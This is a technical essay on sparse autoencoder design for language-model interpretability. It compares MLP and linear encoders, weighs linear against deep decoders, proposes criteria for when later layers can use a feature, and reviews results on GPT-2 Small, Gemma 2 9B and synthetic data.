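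The middle row needs some care because, as O'Neill and colleagues write the objective, the two encoders minimized only reconstruction error, while the iterative method also had a sparsity penalty. With more directions than dimensions, many dense codes reconstruct an activation perfectly, so reconstruction error alone does not single out the sparse one. The missing penalty may account for part of the iterative method's lead.

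When the methods had to learn everything, the MLP's advantage in recovering codes nearly vanished. The two encoders also performed about equally across a range of N and M, with the MLP slightly ahead as M increased. This setting is the closest to practice, so its result is the least encouraging for MLP encoders. However, the training set had only 1,024 samples, and a more flexible encoder might benefit from more data.

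The MLP learned better dictionary directions, with an MCC about 10% above the SAE's. Running iterative inference on the SAE's dictionary gave codes about as good as the SAE encoder's. Both results suggest that the dictionary limited the quality of the codes, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues later reached the same conclusion from their own experiments. Since finding the best code under a poor dictionary doesn't recover the true code, a better encoder may help most by improving the dictionary during training.

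### What a linear decoder rules out

O'Neill and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with a complex encoder can still have a linear decoder, which is useful for steering. The linear decoder is also the best answer to the worry that a strong encoder will invent features, because it limits which invented features can reduce the loss.

In the earlier example of a latent for "exactly one of A and B", d_A and d_B are perpendicular unit directions. The latent's best decoder direction is their average, scaled to length one. This leaves a squared error of ½ on each input where the latent fires, which separate latents for A and B would avoid.

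Adding a sparsity penalty doesn't reverse the ranking. For an activation x of length one and a single active latent with direction d, the best weight is d·x − λ/2, and the loss is then

1 − (d·x − λ/2)²

Here d·x is 1 for the matching separate latent and 0.707 for the "exactly one" latent. The separate latent has the lower loss for every λ below 2, and above that both latents are zero because of the penalty. If the dictionary already has latents for A and B, adding the "exactly one" latent does not lower the loss.

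The same reasoning applies to any latent. Let r be the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. Adding a latent with weight z and unit direction d changes the loss by

z² − 2z(d·r) + λz

This is an improvement only if d·r is greater than (z + λ)/2. So the unexplained part must tend to point along one fixed direction on the inputs where the latent fires. An MLP encoder might be able to compute whether a place name has an odd number of letters, but a latent for this would not lower the loss unless the activations of such names shared a direction.

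A linear decoder protects well against properties that an encoder computes but that have no direction of their own in the activations. Passing the linear-decoder test is therefore evidence for linear representation, but not for linear accessibility, since feature four passes it with a multilayer encoder.

A linear decoder also doesn't establish that the model uses a latent. An image model might describe each animal by 50 measurements, such as size and tail length, each with its own direction. Later layers read the measurements and never compute the species. If all giraffes have similar measurements, their activations share a direction, so one "giraffe" latent can replace 50 others with little error. The sparsity penalty will favor that latent, and a linear decoder can represent it. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, raises a similar concern about latents for common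 combinations of features. In *Identifying functionally important features with end to end sparse dictionary learning*, Apollo Research makes the broader point that a feature's effect on reconstruction error may not match its importance to the network's performance. Apollo Research adds that this mismatch would be harmless if activations consisted of a small, finite set of true features, which is close to what the stronger-encoder view assumes.

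### A strong encoder that reconstructs well and finds the wrong features

Even when the features are linear, better reconstruction can come with worse features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. One type, the matching pursuit SAE, has a linear decoder but a more powerful encoder. The encoder picks the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what remains.

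The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best of all the SAEs tested, but its directions matched the true ones poorly, and its latents were poor detectors of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and so more interference, the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations better but recovered the true features less well, while the other SAEs got worse at reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the matching pursuit SAE was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

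A rough calculation shows why fewer dimensions would help the procedure do this. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a random vector accounts for about 2% of the vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. The procedure can make a gain of this kind at every step. A linear decoder does not prevent this, because each gain is a real reduction in error along a fixed direction. A strong encoder has more freedom to fire a latent whenever the latent's direction happens to reduce the error, whether or not the corresponding feature is present.

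The benchmark is a hard test for strong encoders for two reasons. The SAEs had a quarter as many latents as features, so no encoder could have returned the full true code. The features were also already close to linearly accessible, which left a nonlinear encoder little to gain. Supervised linear classifiers detected the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test an MLP encoder, whose errors may differ.

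### When the decoder has hidden layers too

The protection from a linear decoder disappears in a deep SAE. Suppose that one latent, p, is 1 when exactly one of A and B is present, and another, q, is 1 when A is present. A decoder with a hidden layer can compute

ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p)

which is 1 when B is present and 0 otherwise. It can then write this value along d_B and q along d_A, which reconstructs every combination of A and B perfectly. The "exactly one" latent no longer costs anything in accuracy.

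It can even make the code sparser. When only A is present, the new code has two active latents instead of the one it would have with separate latents for A and B. When both are present, it has one instead of two. If A occurs with B more often than without it, the new code has fewer active latents on average, so training for sparsity would favor it.

A deep decoder can go further and unpack several features from one latent. Let a single latent v equal 1 for A alone, 2 for B alone and 3 for both. With three hidden units, the decoder can recover

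A = ReLU(v) − 2ReLU(v − 1) + 2ReLU(v − 2)
B = ReLU(v − 1) − ReLU(v − 2)

The code never has more than one active latent, and the reconstruction is perfect, but the latent has no single meaning and no fixed direction in the activation.

The loss permits these constructions, but training may not find them. In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham (2025) considers the milder possibility that the encoder's hidden layers group features that occur together and the decoder's hidden layers separate them again. Abraham accepts that the added nonlinearities obscure how a latent relates to the model's mechanisms, but suggests that this may be acceptable when the aim is to find meaningful latents and explain when they are active.

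## The case for defining features by what later layers can use

We can define a feature of the model as a property that later layers can use, whichever encoder found it. This definition depends directly on what the model can read. The argument for a weak encoder relies on the encoder's form as a proxy for this, and the argument for a strong encoder doesn't depend on it.

Researchers at Apollo Research defend a version of this view in a forum post, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish "features of the activations", which explain the statistics of a layer's activations, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. In one of their examples, a model's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as unrelated. The curve appears in the activations, but no later computation depends on it. In another example, an SAE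 might cut a curve in ten dimensions into 500 short segments, while the later layers work with 100 directions, spaced more finely where the model needs precision. A stronger encoder could fit the 500 segments better without getting closer to the 100 directions.

### Four criteria

Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function from the input text to a number, so features can exist without any model. To say which of them belong to a layer, one has to give "can use" a definite meaning. Here are four candidates, roughly from strictest to loosest, for a feature with value zᵢ and direction dᵢ:

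- Affine reading: one fixed vector w and constant b satisfy |w·x + b − zᵢ| < ε on every input under consideration. This is linear accessibility with a constant added.
- Threshold reading: for some w and b, w·x + b is above zero exactly when the feature is present.
- Downstream recovery: some function g that the remaining layers can compute satisfies |g(x) − zᵢ| < ε on every input.
- Predicted effect: moving the activation from x to x + δdᵢ changes the output from F(x) to the output that the description of the feature predicts. F stands for the remaining layers.

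For an on-or-off feature, affine reading with ε below ½ implies threshold reading, because w·x + b − ½ is then positive exactly when the feature is present. Threshold reading makes downstream recovery possible if the model has a layer left to do it. The predicted-effect criterion is the least strict about reading, since it doesn't require any part of the model to recover the value. Shi and colleagues likewise note that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing it accurately. But none of the other criteria implies predicted effect, because a model can ignore a feature that it could easily read.

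The table applies the criteria to the four-feature example, where each weight is 0 or 1 and at most two features are active. The reading x₁ − 0.289 is always within 0.289 of the value of feature one.

| Criterion | Feature one | Feature four |
|---|---|---|
| Affine reading | passes for ε = 0.29 | fails for every ε below 0.5 |
| Threshold reading | passes | fails |
| Downstream recovery | passes with one layer left | passes with two layers left |
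| Predicted effect | depends on the later weights | depends on the later weights |

The last row also depends on how specific the prediction is. If the rest of the model outputs only x₁, adding feature four changes the output as d₄ predicts, but adding a smaller amount of feature one has the same effect. If the rest of the model instead outputs √3·min(x₁, x₂, x₃), adding feature four to e₁ raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding more of feature one leaves it at 0. An intervention is good evidence for a feature only if the prediction includes this kind of comparison with other features.

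### Why a small reading error matters

A model usually has to combine a feature with others to use it, and a threshold reading may not be good enough for this. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a stricter definition for on-or-off features, called ε-linear representation. This is the affine reading above, with a single error bound for all features.

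Suppose p and q are readings of two features, each within ε of the true value (1 if the feature is present, 0 if it is absent), with ε below ½, and let s = p + q. A neuron that computes ReLU(s − 1) is then within 2ε of the value for "both present". If a second neuron computes ReLU(s), the difference ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is within 2ε of the value for "at least one present". For example, if exactly one feature is present, s lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, so the first neuron outputs at most 2ε and the difference is at least 1 − 2ε. The next layer can therefore combine any two features that it can read accurately.

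The error bound doubles with each combination. If it starts at 0.05, it reaches 0.8 after four layers, which is useless for an on-or-off value. The model can prevent this by cleaning up its readings. For instance,

2ReLU(p − ¼) − 2ReLU(p − ¾)

is exactly 0 for p up to ¼ and exactly 1 for p from ¾ upwards. This costs two neurons per feature, which is too many if features outnumber neurons. Hänni and colleagues construct "error correction" layers that share neurons between features, and use them to run circuits of many layers in superposition.

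Feature one shows what can go wrong when the error is larger. Its reading is x₁ − 0.289, and by symmetry feature two's is x₂ − 0.289, so the neuron for "both present" computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.577). It outputs 0.423 on e₁ + e₂, where both features are present, but 0.577 on e₁ + d₄, where feature two is absent. The general recipe therefore fails here, though the combination can still be computed, because a neuron that also subtracts x₃ can tell these cases apart.

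If a feature only has to be readable with a threshold, its readings when present and absent can be arbitrarily close. Suppose the reading is 0.51 when the feature is present and 0.49 when it is absent. A later neuron has to multiply the difference by 40 to turn these into 0.9 and 0.1, which also turns an interference of 0.005 in the original reading into an error of 0.2.

Hänni and colleagues also state a theorem that some separable features cannot be combined at all in one layer. Their example has two coordinates between −1 and 1, with each feature present when its coordinate is positive. They argue that no MLP layer makes "both present" separable. This seems too strong, since min(x₁, x₂) is positive exactly when both coordinates are, and one layer of ReLU neurons followed by a weighted sum can compute it. The proof does rule out a reading that stays below ε when the combined feature is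 absent and above 1 − ε when it is present, for a fixed ε below ½. Such a reading would have to jump between points arbitrarily close together, which no finite weights can do. So separable features may still be combinable in one layer, but without the guaranteed margin that a real network with interference needs.

### Usable information

The criteria for reading a feature differ mainly in which functions count as readers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general measure with this choice built in. Let V be a class of readers, each of which takes x and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The uncertainty that remains after reading x is

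H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that readers f in V can approach

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that do not see x. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible reader, this is Shannon mutual information. If V contains only affine readers that predict a normal distribution of fixed width, it is the variance of Y times R², the share of variance that the best linear regression explains. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the original text, but a reader that can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information.

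Feature four can be hidden just as well from a simple reader. Suppose it is present half the time, always alone. When it is absent, suppose zero and the three pairs of other features occur in the proportions from the earlier proof, so that the average activation is also d₄, as it is when the feature is present. An affine reader must then give the same average reading whether feature four is present or absent, so its R² is zero. A threshold unit with a smooth (logistic) output does no better, because its average log loss is lowest when its output does not depend on the activation. Both readers get 0 bits of usable information about feature four, while a reader that can compute √3·min(x₁, x₂, x₃) gets the full 1 bit.

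Unlike Shannon information, usable information can grow from layer to layer, so it can measure the effect noted earlier, that layers make properties readable. If two layers of the model compute the minimum, the information about feature four that an affine reader can use rises from 0 bits to 1 bit.

The choice of V therefore settles much of the dispute about encoders. If V contains only single neurons, a feature has to be readable in one step, and a single-layer encoder is roughly the right tool. If V contains what ten remaining layers can compute, an MLP encoder with one hidden layer is well within what V allows. The measure does not determine which V is right. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version of the measure, which is the information usable beyond what another variable provides. This version could show whether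 a new latent adds anything for a given V.

The measure is an average, while the criteria above require success on every input, and the difference can be large. For example, a unit that fires when d₄·x exceeds 0.8 correctly fires for feature four, alone or with one other feature, and stays off when any other feature is active alone. But it wrongly fires on pairs of other features. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, about 3% of the unit's firings are false alarms, ignoring inputs with more than two active features. If each is active on 10% of inputs, the share is about 20%. Feature four fails the threshold criterion in both cases, but at 1% a model could still get a lot of use out of this unit.

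Use comes in degrees like this, but a definition based on it can be precise if each claim that a feature is usable includes the reader class, the error and the distribution of inputs. "Readable with 3% false alarms by one neuron", for example, is more informative than a yes or no. Any cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary, and a strict one also limits how many features a layer can hold.

### Available is not the same as used

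A more serious problem is that a model can make a feature available and never use it. Hänni and colleagues prove a case of this for an MLP layer with random Gaussian weights. If inputs are sparse and the layer is wide enough, a linear map can compute from the layer's output, with small error, whether both features are present for every pair of input features. With 1,000 input features, there are 499,500 pairs. The linear map adds the outputs of neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracts the outputs of neurons that they push in opposite directions. If both features are present, the added neurons have larger outputs on average. Otherwise, the two groups roughly cancel.

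Nobody trained this layer to compute any of the pairs, and later layers may not read them. Meeting even the strictest reading criterion is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a feature. Hänni and colleagues conclude that researchers should be cautious about how many SAE features they think the model actively uses. They also suggest that the same effect may explain why researchers can probe language models for arbitrary combinations of concepts.

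The Apollo Research post gives an example in the opposite direction, where most of the structure is unused because of what the model is computing. Ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only a weighted sum of them, w·a, where a is the vector of activations and w is the vector of weights. Any change δ to the activations with w·δ = 0 leaves this sum unchanged, so nine of the ten dimensions have no effect on the output. An affine map can read those nine dimensions perfectly, and a decomposition of the activations cannot show that they are by-products.

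In this case, w is easy to inspect. The post also describes a harder case, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The functions' ten-dimensional subspaces then overlap, and an SAE could find many directions that look related to some task but that no later layer uses.

A commenter on *activation space interpretability may be doomed* objected that, in at least one of the post's examples, the split of the activation space into separate parts should in principle be detectable without looking at later layers. A co-author replied that the existence of such structure doesn't show that the model uses it, but agreed that the post contains no conclusive argument. The post's examples show that interpreting activations without later layers can fail, but not how often it does in trained models.

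The best reply is to distinguish what is available to later layers, which affine reading, threshold reading and downstream recovery concern, from what the model uses, which only predicted effect concerns. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scale of claims about features. They treat "accessibility" as a much weaker claim than "causal deployment", which means that an intervention changes behavior through the claimed pathway. A feature that is available but unused may still matter to someone monitoring the model, since a monitor can read it, but it shouldn't appear in an explanation of how the model works. Some SAEs are trained with losses meant to ensure that the model uses their features, instead of being checked for this afterwards.

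### How much the remaining layers may do

A feature may be read only several layers after it appears, as feature four would have to be. Downstream recovery handles this by counting the remaining layers, and a researcher can report how many are needed before an affine reading becomes possible. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from other positions, so the researcher has to check that the later reading comes from the original activation, for example by changing only that activation.

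But if a feature is "whatever the rest of the model can compute", almost any property of the prompt may count as one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, a transformer language model with random initial weights gives different prompts different activations at the last position, with probability one, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same activation. With unlimited computation, one could therefore recover the whole prompt from a single activation, and with it every property of the prompt.

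In practice, the reader's computation is limited. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt, but it needs the activations at every position, and it tries candidate tokens one by one until the model reproduces the observed activation. They leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last activation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats efficient computation as the difficulty, since the answer is already unique. The model's remaining layers cannot run a search like this, but with freely chosen weights they could still compute a great many things, including properties that the trained model never computes.

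Interventions don't automatically solve this problem. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds some variable with the same part from another input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers can first transform the activations with any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task can be made to fit any network that solves it.

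Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this problem occurs in practice. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a nonlinear transformation, the proposed algorithm reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, because the transformation had in effect learned to do the task itself.

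One useful restriction is to require that the result generalize. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear transformation failed on the new names. A second is to limit the transformation, for example to linear maps. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy followed the model's own progress in training fairly closely. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear representation but say they cannot formally justify the inference.

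A linear decoder already imposes a restriction of this kind on an SAE, because changing one latent moves the activation along one fixed direction, whichever encoder is used. Successfully intervening on a latent in a deep SAE is weaker evidence because deep SAEs don't have this restriction.

The natural way to restrict downstream recovery is to keep the model's trained weights. A feature then counts as recoverable if an affine map can read it from some later activation, not merely if later layers could compute it with different weights. This excludes most features that an unrestricted reader could find, such as the number of letters in a place name, unless the model happens to make them readable. Some features that the model doesn't use can still pass, because a trained layer may produce readable combinations by accident, as a random layer does. This is therefore a reasonable test of whether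 a feature is available to later layers, but showing that the model uses the feature still requires an intervention.

### Whether features are units at all

All four criteria apply to a candidate feature that has already been identified. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether a model's computation divides into such candidates at all. In a comment, its author defines a feature, for this hypothesis, as a linear direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. The hypothesis is that one can usefully break any mechanism down into such features.

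A chess program may rank one move above another because of a long search through possible continuations. It stores an explicit value for the ranking, but the reasons behind it may exist only in the search as a whole, with no direction that represents them. Conversely, a counter in a loop has a definite function and could pass all four criteria, but it corresponds to nothing in the input, so a person who looks only at which texts activate it may find it meaningless.

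Even features that pass may not fit together in one dictionary. In the earlier example of an image model that describes animals by 50 measurements, suppose some later circuits read "giraffe" and others read "tail length". Both features are readable and have predictable effects. But the giraffe direction is a sum of measurement directions, so a decoder that adds up the animals and the measurements at their full values counts the same activation twice. No encoder, however deep, can fix this, because the conflict comes from requiring the features at their full values to sum to the activation.

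A defender of the use-based definition can accept these points, since one can test each feature separately without assuming that the features together account for the whole computation. But the list of features that pass may be incomplete, and those features may not decompose the activation as an SAE does.

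## What deeper encoders have gained in practice

Under any definition of a feature, a deeper encoder is worth using only if it improves the codes or the dictionary on a real model. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, where an MLP encoder did better than a single-layer one on both reconstruction and interpretability scores. But experiments on other models suggest that the encoder causes only a small part of an SAE's error, so it isn't clear where the improvement came from.

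### An MLP encoder on GPT-2 Small

O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on 768-dimensional residual stream activations at layer 9, taken from 406 million tokens of web text. Each learned a dictionary of 16,896 latents. The first was a standard SAE with a ReLU. The second had the same kind of linear decoder but an MLP encoder with one hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third, the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), had no encoder and ran 100 steps of sparse inference on each batch. All three used the same learning rate and L1 penalty.

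| Method | Encoder weights | Normalized squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median interpretability score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer encoder | 13.0 million | 0.061 | 35.66 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 149.2 million | 0.055 | 31.13 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | none | 0.070 | 18.56 | none | about 0.6 |

L0 is the average number of active latents per activation, and a dead latent is one that never fires. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude biases. LCA's codes are never exactly zero, so its L0 counts only values above 0.00001.

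An SAE can usually reduce its error by using more latents, so a lower error alone is weak evidence of a better encoder. The MLP encoder had about 10% less error than the single-layer encoder while using 13% fewer latents per activation. It also had fewer working latents in total, about 13,200 against 15,000. The improvement in reconstruction is real but modest, and the comparison uses only one penalty strength for each method.

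The difference in interpretability is much larger. O'Neill and colleagues scored 500 random latents from each method. For each latent, they collected the ten tokens that activated it most strongly in a 13.1-million-token test set. They also multiplied its dictionary direction by the model's output matrix to get a rough list of the next tokens it makes more or less likely. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of the latent from the ten tokens and this list. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on new examples, at least five where it was and five where it was not. The score is the F1 of these judgments, which is high only if the judge finds most of the active examples and seldom calls an inactive one active.

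The single-layer encoder's median F1 of about 0.6 is surprisingly low, no better than a judge would get by always answering "active". With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, that judge would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The MLP encoder's 0.83 is clearly better, but part of its lead may come from a weak baseline.

O'Neill and colleagues also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, which is too large for the sample they describe. The test compares ranks across groups, and its statistic can't exceed the number of observations minus one, which is 1,499 for 500 latents from each of three methods. They must therefore have used several scores per latent or more latents than they describe. If they treated several scores from one latent as independent, they overstated the significance. A gap of 0.23 between medians over hundreds of latents is still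 unlikely to be chance.

Dead latents are another possible explanation. Suppose the latents that died under the MLP encoder were the ones that would have been hardest to explain. Removing the standard SAE's worst-scoring latents until 78% of the dictionary was left would have the same effect, and would raise its median to the score previously at the 56th percentile. This could account for the whole difference only if the standard SAE's scores jumped from 0.6 to 0.83 between the 50th and 56th percentiles, which seems unlikely.

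The two encoders' latents could also differ in kind. O'Neill and colleagues give three example explanations for each encoder. The MLP's include "than" in comparisons and "to" before a verb of purpose, while the standard SAE's include "first" in "first come, first served" and the punctuation in timestamps. Common grammatical patterns like the MLP's may be easier to explain and recognize. But six examples are too few to show that the latents differ in this way, and the average working latent fired on about 0.24% of tokens with either encoder, so the MLP's latents didn't fire more often overall.

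O'Neill and colleagues say the MLP encoder's lead over the standard SAE needs investigation, and they attribute LCA's low score to poor tuning. They also note that explanations based only on a latent's strongest activations can miss what it does at weaker ones. They did not include TopK or JumpReLU encoders, so the comparison is with an older type of SAE. Their result counts against the fear that a stronger encoder must produce uninterpretable latents, but it does not settle whether a high-scoring latent belongs to the model.

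### The cost of the hidden layer

The three methods used the same training data and dictionary size, but not the same number of parameters or amount of compute. The MLP encoder had 11.5 times as many weights as the single-layer encoder. With their decoders included, the two models had 162 million and 26 million weights. A standard SAE with 162 million weights could have 105,600 latents, more than six times as many as either model had. The experiment therefore shows what a hidden layer adds to a dictionary of fixed size, but not whether it is the best use of the extra weights.

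Nearly all of the extra weights connect the 8,448 hidden units to the 16,896 latents. With only 768 hidden units, the encoder would have 13.6 million weights, about 5% more than the single-layer encoder. O'Neill and colleagues did not try a hidden layer this narrow on GPT-2. In their synthetic tests, recovery of both codes and directions improved roughly in line with hidden width, then dropped slightly at 512 units, so a narrow hidden layer might lose much of the benefit.

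When O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders on the true codes in the synthetic tests, the MLP encoders overtook the single-layer encoder after about the same total compute, whatever their width. Past that point, more compute helped only the MLPs. There is no such comparison for GPT-2.

O'Neill and colleagues also did not report the effect on GPT-2's own predictions. The usual measure is the share of loss recovered when the reconstruction replaces the activation. With L for the loss on the next token, it is

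(L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A reconstruction could have a lower squared error and still lose something that the later layers need. Without this test, the GPT-2 result is about fitting activations and explaining latents, and it leaves the model's use of either one unmeasured.

### Hidden layers on both sides

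Abraham's deep SAEs, from February 2025, were also trained on GPT-2 Small, but had hidden layers in the decoder as well as the encoder. Abraham trained three SAEs on the residual stream after layer 8, each with 24,576 latents and a TopK step that kept 128. The first was a standard SAE. The second had a hidden layer of 1,536 units on each side of the sparse code. The third had two hidden layers on each side, with 1,536 and 3,072 units in the encoder and the same sizes in reverse order in the decoder.

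Abraham scored these three SAEs with an automated interpretability pipeline from the research group EleutherAI. As in the procedure above, one language model explains each latent and another tests the explanation. The detection score measures how well the second model predicts whether a latent is active anywhere in a passage, and the fuzzing score measures how well it judges which words activated the latent. Both deep SAEs scored slightly higher than the standard one on detection and no lower on fuzzing.

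This is a much smaller gain than the MLP encoder's, and Abraham doesn't claim that the deep SAEs are more interpretable. The deeper SAEs had many more dead latents (those that had not fired in 1.5 million inputs), and Abraham thinks these differences almost certainly affected the scores. The deeper SAEs were also larger, with 78 million and 163 million weights compared with the standard SAE's 38 million. Abraham suggests repeating the test with fewer latents in the deeper SAEs to even out the sizes.

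In a separate test with 12,288 latents, an SAE with one hidden layer in both its encoder and decoder reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of active latents. Abraham points out that this is expected of a more expressive model. The two SAEs also used different methods to prevent dead latents.

These results are hard to use as evidence about encoders because the decoder also has hidden layers, and any gains could come partly from them. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, both decoders were linear, so only the encoders differed in kind. An SAE with Abraham's encoder and a linear decoder would separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's, but Abraham did not train one.

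Abraham's results show that latents can stay interpretable when the encoder has extra layers. In the first deep SAE, for instance, one latent responded to words about time and another to physical sensations. Abraham had thought interpretable latents fairly unlikely if superposition alone explained why SAEs work, since more layers could easily have mixed the features up again.

### How much of the error comes from the encoder

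Another approach is to take a good standard SAE and estimate how much of its error a better encoder could remove. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) did this for Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper behind the IAIFI summary mentioned earlier. Gemma 2 9B has roughly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

They first split the error into two parts. Let e = x − x̂ be the error on an activation x, and let B be the matrix for which Bx predicts e best. Then

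linear error = Bx
nonlinear error = e − Bx

If the SAE has no latent for a feature, and that feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to those of the other features, the missing contribution is close to a linear function of x, so it shows up mostly in the linear error. Mistakes about which latents should be active depend on thresholds and combinations of features, so many of them probably show up in the nonlinear error.

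For SAEs at layer 20 with about 60 active latents, the nonlinear error was about 12.2% of the variance of the activations, whatever the size of the dictionary. The total unexplained share fell with the number of latents W, approximately as

0.186 + 2.708 / W^0.317

If this trend continued, even an enormous SAE would leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained.

To measure how much of the SAE error came from the encoder, Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy method that builds a new code for every activation, using the same number of active latents as the original code. The total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%. The nonlinear error fell from 12.2% to 11.7% of the variance, so the encoder contributed about half a percentage point. For comparison, a linear map from the SAE outputs of earlier components of the model could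 predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, while pursuit removed about 4% of it.

Engels and colleagues suspect that pursuit mostly corrected simple linear errors, such as reconstructions that are too short. The SAEs' reconstructions were on average about 10% shorter than the activations. Correcting their length is useful but doesn't require finding different features.

The nonlinear error also doesn't seem to be a collection of features that the encoder missed. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. If the nonlinear error isn't a sum of a few fixed directions, no encoder can remove it while the decoder stays linear. A decoder with hidden layers might be able to,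 which could be one reason deep SAEs reconstruct better.

The encoder's true share could be larger than measured, because gradient pursuit is greedy and doesn't always find the best code. The measurements also can't show how good a dictionary trained with a stronger encoder would be, because each dictionary was trained together with a single-layer encoder.

Engels and colleagues also found that adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, the MLP encoder's 10% reduction in error should have improved the model's predictions a little.

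Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the MLP encoder's extra weights might have helped if they had been used to widen the SAE instead. Going from 16,896 to 105,600 latents would reduce the unexplained variance by about 18%, from 0.310 to 0.255. The MLP encoder reduced it by 10% with the same number of weights. The models and types of SAE are different, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously, but a wider standard SAE could plausibly match the MLP encoder on reconstruction. Whether it could also match the interpretability scores is less clear.

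The gain from better inference is sometimes larger. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, iterative inference recovered noticeably more of the model's loss with highly compressed dictionaries. But that paper's encoders had to read each latent along its own dictionary direction, so they couldn't choose other directions to cancel interference. An ordinary single-layer encoder can, so iterative inference would probably have improved less on it.

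### Better inference with the same dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a similar test on synthetic data, where the true codes and directions are known. They used 50 to 10,000 features, with ten active at a time in the main comparisons. In the training data, one feature never appeared with half of the others. The test data included these missing combinations.

They trained several types of SAE, froze the dictionaries, and replaced the encoders with FISTA, a faster version of the iterative method ISTA. The SAEs' own codes had a mean correlation with the true codes (MCC) of about 0.15 to 0.4. FISTA's codes were about as poor with the same dictionaries, whether it started from zero or from the SAE's code. With the true dictionary, FISTA's MCC was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations of features, for every number of features tested, and at least 0.83 on new combinations. The activations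 contained enough information to recover the codes, so the poor results came from the learned dictionaries.

The dictionaries failed because their directions were wrong. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. Correcting the lengths of the directions made no difference. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary, did much better with 100 features, reaching a cosine similarity above 0.9, but it also failed with 5,000.

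"The bottleneck is the dictionary" is a fair summary of these results, but three details weaken it. First, better inference helped somewhat after tuning. FISTA's initial sparsity penalty was 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried a range of values. With 5,000 features and the best penalty, FISTA raised the MCC of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4. That gain isn't negligible, but the resulting score is still far below the score with the true dictionary.

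Second, some of the SAEs were barely sparse. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents on each input, though only ten features were present, so it is no surprise that they learned poor directions. The TopK SAE, which can't activate too many latents, learned good directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. FISTA on the TopK SAE's dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations. In another experiment with 100 features, the TopK SAE's own codes scored only 0.35 to 0.45. If the two runs are comparable, the encoder was the main obstacle once the dictionary was good.

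Third, the failure at 5,000 features may partly reflect a shortage of examples. The largest tests had 5,000 training samples and 5,000 features, with ten active in each sample, so each feature appeared about ten times on average. In O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the average latent fired more than 800,000 times in training. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data, the SAEs still did poorly with up to 100,000 samples, but that test used only 100 features.

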